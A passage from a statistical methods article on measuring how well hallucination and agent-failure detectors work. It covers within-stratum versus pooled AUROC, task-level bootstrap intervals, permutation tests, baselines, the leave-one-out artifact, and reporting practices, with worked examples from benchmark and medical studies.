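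This also happens with real detectors. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compares 16 hallucination detectors on 17 datasets. It groups the detectors by what they need from the language model: only its text (black-box), its token probabilities (gray-box), or its activations and attention (white-box). On Llama 3.2 3B, the average over datasets is 0.665 for gray-box methods, 0.661 for black-box and 0.659 for white-box. Eight of the 17 datasets are question answering, so that scenario gets nearly half the weight. Weighting the benchmark's eight scenarios equally changes the averages to 0.642, 0.640 and 0.652, respectively. The white-box methods move from last place to first, though all these differences are small.

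For the four-token probe of mathematical solutions, Bulut chose failure weights in advance and also reported results under pair weights. Each problem had 256 attempts. A problem with 216 failures counts 12 times as much as one with 18 under failure weights, but only twice as much under pair weights (8,640 pairs against 4,284). Switching to pair weights raised the within-problem AUROC from 0.496 to 0.515 because the early signal was strongest in a few problems with rare failures. Neither value differs detectably from chance, but the upper confidence limit rose from 0.527 to 0.562, so the size of the effect the data can exclude depends on the weights.

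### Intervals from resampled strata

A bootstrap draws a new sample from the data with replacement, recomputes the AUROC, and repeats this perhaps 2,000 times. The middle 95% of the results form the 95% confidence interval. Attempts at the same task resemble one another, so the researcher should draw whole tasks, with all their attempts. Drawing single attempts would treat ten attempts at one task as ten independent pieces of evidence and usually make the interval too narrow.

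Bulut's two difficulty proxies show how much the number of strata affects the width of the interval. The AUROC is 0.873 (interval 0.870 to 0.876) from 91,573 mathematical problems and 0.917 (interval 0.875 to 0.938) from 64 science questions. The second interval is about ten times as wide, although the mathematical collection has only 12 times as many attempts.

The resampled unit should be the one the claim generalizes over. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues resample combinations of model and task for most results, but resample models when asking whether stronger models' failures are harder to recognize. To compare two detectors, they apply both to the same resamples and compute the difference on each.

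Repeating an experiment on the same questions is no substitute for resampling the questions. Ghinassi and colleagues re-split their data at random 100 times. The pooled AUROC of self-consistency on Gemini's answers had a standard deviation of only 0.005 across the re-splits, but resampling the questions gave a 95% interval of 0.576 to 0.618. The variation across re-splits comes only from how the data were split, so it doesn't show how the detector would do on new questions.

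### Permutation tests and sample size

To test whether a detector has any skill within strata, a researcher can repeatedly shuffle the failure labels inside each stratum, which keeps its number of failures fixed, and recompute the within-stratum AUROC each time. If the real value lies well outside the range of shuffled values, chance is a poor explanation for it. Shuffling labels across the whole test set also breaks the link between stratum and label, so a detector that only recognizes strata would pass easily.

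With P_k failures and N_k successes in stratum k, and no ties, the shuffled values have a standard deviation of

σ = √[Σ P_k N_k (P_k + N_k + 1) / 12] / Σ P_k N_k

If every task has r attempts, this simplifies to √[(r + 1) / (12 × pairs)]. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues take 0.5 + 2.80σ as the smallest AUROC that a study has an 80% chance of detecting at the usual 5% significance level. (For their activation probes, they use a bootstrap standard error in place of σ.)

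Researchers can use the formula to estimate how many tasks a study needs before they pay for any runs. With ten attempts per task, detecting an AUROC of 0.55 takes about 2,900 same-task pairs. A task with five failures and five successes supplies 25 pairs, and a task with one failure supplies nine, so the study needs between 115 and 320 tasks with mixed outcomes. Detecting 0.52 takes about 18,000 pairs, or 720 to 2,000 such tasks. The agent may solve or fail many other tasks on every attempt, and those runs cost money but supply no pairs.

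### Averaging over hospitals

Medical researchers often have a few large strata, such as hospitals, and want to know how performance varies between them. Park, Biswas and colleagues (2026) give a useful example in *Transcriptome-informed multi-modal AI for predicting neoadjuvant therapy response from breast cancer biopsies*. Their system predicts whether drug treatment before surgery will eliminate a patient's invasive cancer. They tested it on 1,412 patients in nine cohorts and chose not to compute one AUROC over all patients, because a model could score well on that metric by separating cohorts with different response rates.

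Instead, they computed an AUROC in each cohort and combined the results with a random-effects average. This assumes that the true AUROC differs between cohorts, with a variance of τ². If v_k is the squared standard error in cohort k, its weight is proportional to

1 / (v_k + τ²)

Including the published τ² of 0.0040 reduces the weight of a cohort with a standard error of 0.02 from nine times to 1.7 times that of a cohort with a standard error of 0.06. Because there were only nine cohorts, the researchers also used the Hartung–Knapp adjustment, which bases the interval on a t-distribution.

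Park and colleagues report an average AUROC of 0.792 (interval for the mean, 0.732 to 0.852), with individual cohorts ranging from 0.658 to 0.880. The published figures imply a 95% range of about 0.63 to 0.95 for the true AUROC in a new cohort, which matters more to a hospital considering the system than the interval for the mean. They call their average a "pooled AUROC", as medical papers often do, although it includes no comparisons between patients in different cohorts.

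Holding the cohort fixed still leaves other differences between patients. The averages within the three molecular subtypes of breast cancer were 0.699, 0.669 and 0.762, all below the overall 0.792. Since response rates differ between subtypes, part of the overall figure probably comes from ranking one subtype above another. (Each subtype average uses a slightly different set of cohorts, so this is not an exact decomposition.)

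Park and colleagues included a cohort in an average only if it had at least 30 pairs. They set this rule in advance and applied it to every method they compared. With fewer pairs, a detector can separate the cases perfectly by luck, and the bootstrap interval can then shrink to the single point 1.

Pair counts are an imperfect guide to precision. Under the formula for σ, an estimate from five failures and six successes (30 pairs) has a standard deviation of 0.18, while one from 500 failures and one success (500 pairs) has a standard deviation of 0.29. It would be better to require a minimum number of cases of the rarer outcome than a minimum number of pairs. A 30-pair minimum is also unsuitable for agent tasks with ten attempts, because it would exclude all of them. With many tiny strata, it is better to add up the within-stratum pairs and resample the tasks to estimate uncertainty.

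### Which baselines to report

| Baseline | What it uses | What a high pooled AUROC suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Question-only | Topic, difficulty rating and simple features of the question | The detector could be ranking questions |
| Text embedding | The question's vector from a small separate encoder | The same, without anyone having to label topics |
| Model identity | The name of the model that answered | The detector could be recognizing models |
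| Pre-generation probe | The model's activations before its first output token | The detector could be reading what the model "knows" about the question |
| Length-only | The length of the answer, or of the run so far | Length could account for the ranking |

The first four are blind baselines, which always score 0.5 among one model's attempts at one question. Length can differ between those attempts and may result from the failure, so a length baseline that scores well needs further investigation. For a run in progress, the baseline may use only the length so far.

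A weak baseline makes any detector look good. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues cite a figure of 0.841 from Ge and colleagues' model of coding tasks, which uses several features of the task. A version that uses only the problem statement reaches 0.786, which would be much less impressive to beat. Bulut also notes that a pre-generation probe would have been a stronger baseline than the text features used in the mathematics study.

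Researchers should train the baseline and the detector on the same tasks, test them on tasks that neither has seen, and report the uncertainty of the difference between them. In Bulut's test on 33 runs, adding early signals slightly raised the baseline's AUROC. The effect reversed when Bulut made one reasonable change, removing the human difficulty rating from both versions. The baseline's AUROC rose to 0.914, and adding the early signals lowered it to 0.879. Every interval for the difference included zero.

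### The leave-one-out trap

If researchers have several runs of each task, a natural baseline is to predict each run's outcome from the failure rate of the task's other runs. They leave out the run itself so that its outcome doesn't help to predict itself. This baseline works for the pooled AUROC when there are many tasks, but its within-task AUROC is meaningless.

Suppose a task has k attempts, of which F failed, and each attempt's failure score is the failure rate among the other k − 1 attempts. A failed attempt scores (F − 1)/(k − 1) because its own failure is left out, while a successful attempt scores F/(k − 1). Every successful attempt therefore has a higher failure score than every failed attempt at the same task, so the within-task AUROC is exactly 0.

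On django-10973, which failed in nine of its ten runs, each failed run scores 8/9 and the single success scores 1. On django-10914, the single failure scores 0 and each success scores 1/9. The 18 same-task pairs that were ties in the earlier example become losses, and the pooled AUROC falls from 0.90 to 0.81. With many tasks, the drop in pooled AUROC is negligible. In the data behind the four-token probe, a baseline of this kind, built from the other 255 attempts at each problem, reached 0.981, compared with the probe's 0.849.

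An AUROC of 0 here is an artifact of the arithmetic, and the right reference for a predictor that ignores the attempt is still 0.5. A worse mistake is to give a trained detector the leave-one-out rate as an input and then test the detector within tasks. Within a task, the rate takes one value for failures and another for successes, so a detector that learned to reverse it could reach an AUROC of 1 without using anything from the run. For this reason, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues give no within-task figure for their predictor that combines the current run with the record of other attempts.

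One remedy is to give every attempt at a task that task's ordinary average, as Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues did for their difficulty oracle. Another is to estimate each task's failure rate from half of its attempts and test only on the other half. All the tested attempts at a task then share a rate computed without their outcomes, but there are fewer pairs to test.

### When strata are thin or continuous

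Sometimes no two examples share a stratum. This can happen when each question has a single answer or when the confounder is continuous, such as length. If nobody has labelled the topics, clusters of similar text can serve as strata.

Chen, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Health-System-Wide Mapping of Demographic Information in Routine Clinical Histopathology*, did this for a model that predicts patients' age group, sex and race from tissue slides. Diagnosis is an obvious confounder because it varies with age, so the researchers converted the diagnosis texts to embeddings and grouped them into clusters. Patients aged 20 to 34 made up 30.3% of the cases in a cluster of benign breast tumors called fibroadenomas, compared with 10.2% of all breast cases. The researchers chose the number of clusters by how well the clusters separated the texts, not by the model's results.

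For age group in breast tissue, the AUROC fell only from 0.882 overall to an average of 0.874 within clusters, weighted by the number of cases. When Chen and colleagues randomly reassigned the cluster labels as a control, the AUROC changed by less than 0.001 on average over all organs and attributes, so splitting up the data doesn't by itself explain the drop. But they divided 46,145 breast cases into just ten clusters, and diagnoses within a cluster could still differ by age.

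A related experiment shows why the control matters. Ordinary balanced training gave an average AUROC of 0.822 for sex. Training on groups of cases with similar diagnoses gave 0.697, and training on groups drawn without regard to diagnosis gave 0.702. Almost all of the drop therefore came from the change in training method rather than from grouping by diagnosis.

### Matching, adjustment and added value

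With a continuous confounder, researchers can match each failure to a success of similar length, adjust the scores for length, or measure what the scores add to a length baseline. Janes and Pepe's work on medical tests shows that these methods answer different questions. The earlier example with an easy and a hard group illustrates the difference, using the detector whose scores are 1.19 higher in the hard group:

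| Analysis | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pool the original data | Ranking of all cases by the score alone | 0.92 |
| Balance the groups, then pool | The same ranking, after removing the difference in failure rates | 0.76 |
| Compare within groups, or adjust the scores | Ranking of cases from the same group | 0.80 |
| Add the score to a baseline that knows the group | Improvement in the ranking of all cases | from 0.90 to 0.954 |

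The second row shows the downward bias that Janes and Pepe warn about in matched data. With many matched strata, the bias can be large. Suppose scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 within each stratum, failures average δ higher than successes, and the strata's average scores vary with a standard deviation of s. Then

within = Φ(δ / √2)

pooled after matching ≈ Φ(δ / √[2(1 + s²)])

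For δ = 1.19, the within-match figure is 0.80, but the pooled figure is 0.72 when s = 1 and 0.65 when s = 2. Researchers can avoid this bias by comparing each failure only with its own matched success and counting how often the failure scores higher.

Perfect matching also forces a baseline that uses only the confounder to score 0.5, so the matched data can't show how useful that baseline would be in practice or how much the detector would improve on it.

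Regression adjustment uses all the data. The researcher estimates how the scores of successes depend on the confounder, then measures how far each example's score lies from the level expected for a success. Suppose successful answers of 100 tokens have an average score of 0.2, the average rises by 0.1 each time the length doubles, and the standard deviation is 0.15 at every length. A 100-token answer with a score of 0.5 and a 400-token answer with a score of 0.7 both lie two standard deviations above their expected scores, so they get the same adjusted score. An ordinary AUROC on the adjusted scores then approximates the comparison at equal lengths. The result depends on the fitted relationship being right, especially at lengths with few successes.

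To measure added value, the researcher fits one predictor on the baseline's inputs and another on those inputs plus the detector's score, then compares the two on new data. With one attempt per question, this is the main way to test for information beyond the question. It can't show how much of the added value comes from information about the attempt, because the detector's score might just capture more about the question than the baseline does.

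To test whether their system's score adds information to nine clinical variables, Park and colleagues fitted a regression in each cohort that predicted the patient's response from the score and those variables. Each increase of 0.1 in the score multiplied the odds of response by 1.46 on average across seven cohorts (95% confidence interval 1.12 to 1.89). They conclude that the score carries information that the clinical variables do not. But the score uses eight of those variables as inputs and can combine them in ways that a simple regression can't, so some of the association could come from the variables themselves. The conclusion therefore also depends on their separate comparison, in which a model that used only clinical variables did worse than their system. The regression also excluded 381 of the 1,412 patients because their records were incomplete.

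An odds ratio shows whether a score adds information, but it doesn't measure how well the score separates two patients with the same clinical variables. A paper that makes claims about both needs an analysis for each.

### What researchers report now

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues say that research on agent failure commonly pools runs from different tasks. Bulut found no question-only baseline in the studies that report high AUROCs for probes applied during reasoning. The closest exception compared its probes with features of the question text, but applied the probes only before the model began to answer.

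OpenHalDet follows better practice in computing each AUROC within a single dataset and averaging the results, so a detector can't raise its score by recognizing which dataset an answer comes from. Li and colleagues also test every detector on the same generated answers with the same labels, which removes many incidental differences between studies.

Confounding within a dataset remains possible. The benchmark gives one figure for RAGTruth, whose three tasks have very different hallucination rates, and one for Belebele, a reading test in many languages. If a model makes more mistakes in some languages, a detector could score well by recognizing the language. The trained detectors can most easily learn such patterns, because Li and colleagues split each dataset at random, keeping only the proportion of hallucinations constant. The 16 detectors don't include a question-only or length-only baseline.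 Both would be easy to add, since the benchmark already stores the questions and answers.

Ghinassi and colleagues prefer the average over their four test parts, but they still pool the data for some comparisons between two methods. They argue that the effect of differences between parts largely cancels when both methods face the same questions. That is true only if both methods' scores shift in the same way between parts, and their own results show that the scores don't always do so. When they removed features from their classifier, features of the reasoning's coherence looked more useful than features of its grounding in the images and sounds by the average over parts, but less useful by the pooled figure.

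Park and colleagues apply the same principle during development. They hold out one cohort at a time, so a model can't score well in validation by memorizing a hospital's quirks or by separating hospitals with different response rates. Developers of failure detectors could hold out whole tasks, topics or source datasets in the same way.

The data researchers publish determine what others can check later. Bulut could compare attempts at the same problem without generating new solutions only because other researchers had released every attempt, including the failures.

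### Choosing strata to suit a result

A researcher who chooses the strata after seeing the scores can often get the conclusion they want. They can make a detector look worse by stratifying on a consequence of failure, such as runaway length, which removes real evidence along with the confounding. They can also make it look better by using strata so broad that confounding remains, or by reporting only the stratum where the detector does best.

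Reporting only the best stratum can make a detector look much better than it is. When Bulut repeated the separate probes for 22 problems with shuffled labels, which contain no signal, the best single-problem AUROC still reached as high as 0.76. The maximum with the real labels at token 4 was 0.92, which is above that range, but an isolated 0.75 would not be evidence of signal.

Fixing the strata and weights in writing before computing any AUROC removes most of the freedom to choose them based on the results. The choices may still be poor, so it also helps to report results with a second set of weights and with coarser or finer strata, and to tell readers if the conclusion changes. Releasing the score, label and stratum of every example lets readers test their own choices.

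Fine strata can leave too little data, but small strata can be informative if there are many of them. LiveClawBench has only two pairs in each of its 500 mixed strata, but the formula for σ gives a standard deviation of 0.018 for the average over all 1,000 pairs, which is small enough to detect an AUROC of about 0.55. For the same number of pairs, three attempts at many tasks are better than ten attempts at a few, because pairs that share an attempt contain some of the same information.

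Having too little data within strata is a real problem when most strata have only one outcome or when a study needs a separate figure for each stratum. Merging similar tasks into broader groups provides more pairs to compare but reintroduces some differences in difficulty. If the interval for AUROC within the broad groups still runs from 0.4 to 0.7, the study can't show whether the detector works within them, even if the interval around the pooled AUROC is narrow.

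### Checklist

- State the decision that the detector will support.
- Fix the strata, weights and minimum counts before computing any AUROC.
- List the failures, successes and pairs in each stratum, or summarize them if there are many, and say how many strata have only one outcome.
- Report the within-stratum AUROC, the pooled AUROC, w and the gap.
- Resample whole strata for intervals, and shuffle labels only within strata.
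- Test question-only, length-only and model-identity baselines on the same examples as the detector.
- Don't use leave-one-out failure rates in a within-stratum comparison.
- If the data are matched, keep the matches together in the analysis.
- With one attempt per question, report added value over the strongest blind baseline.
- Release scores, labels and strata for every attempt, including the failures.
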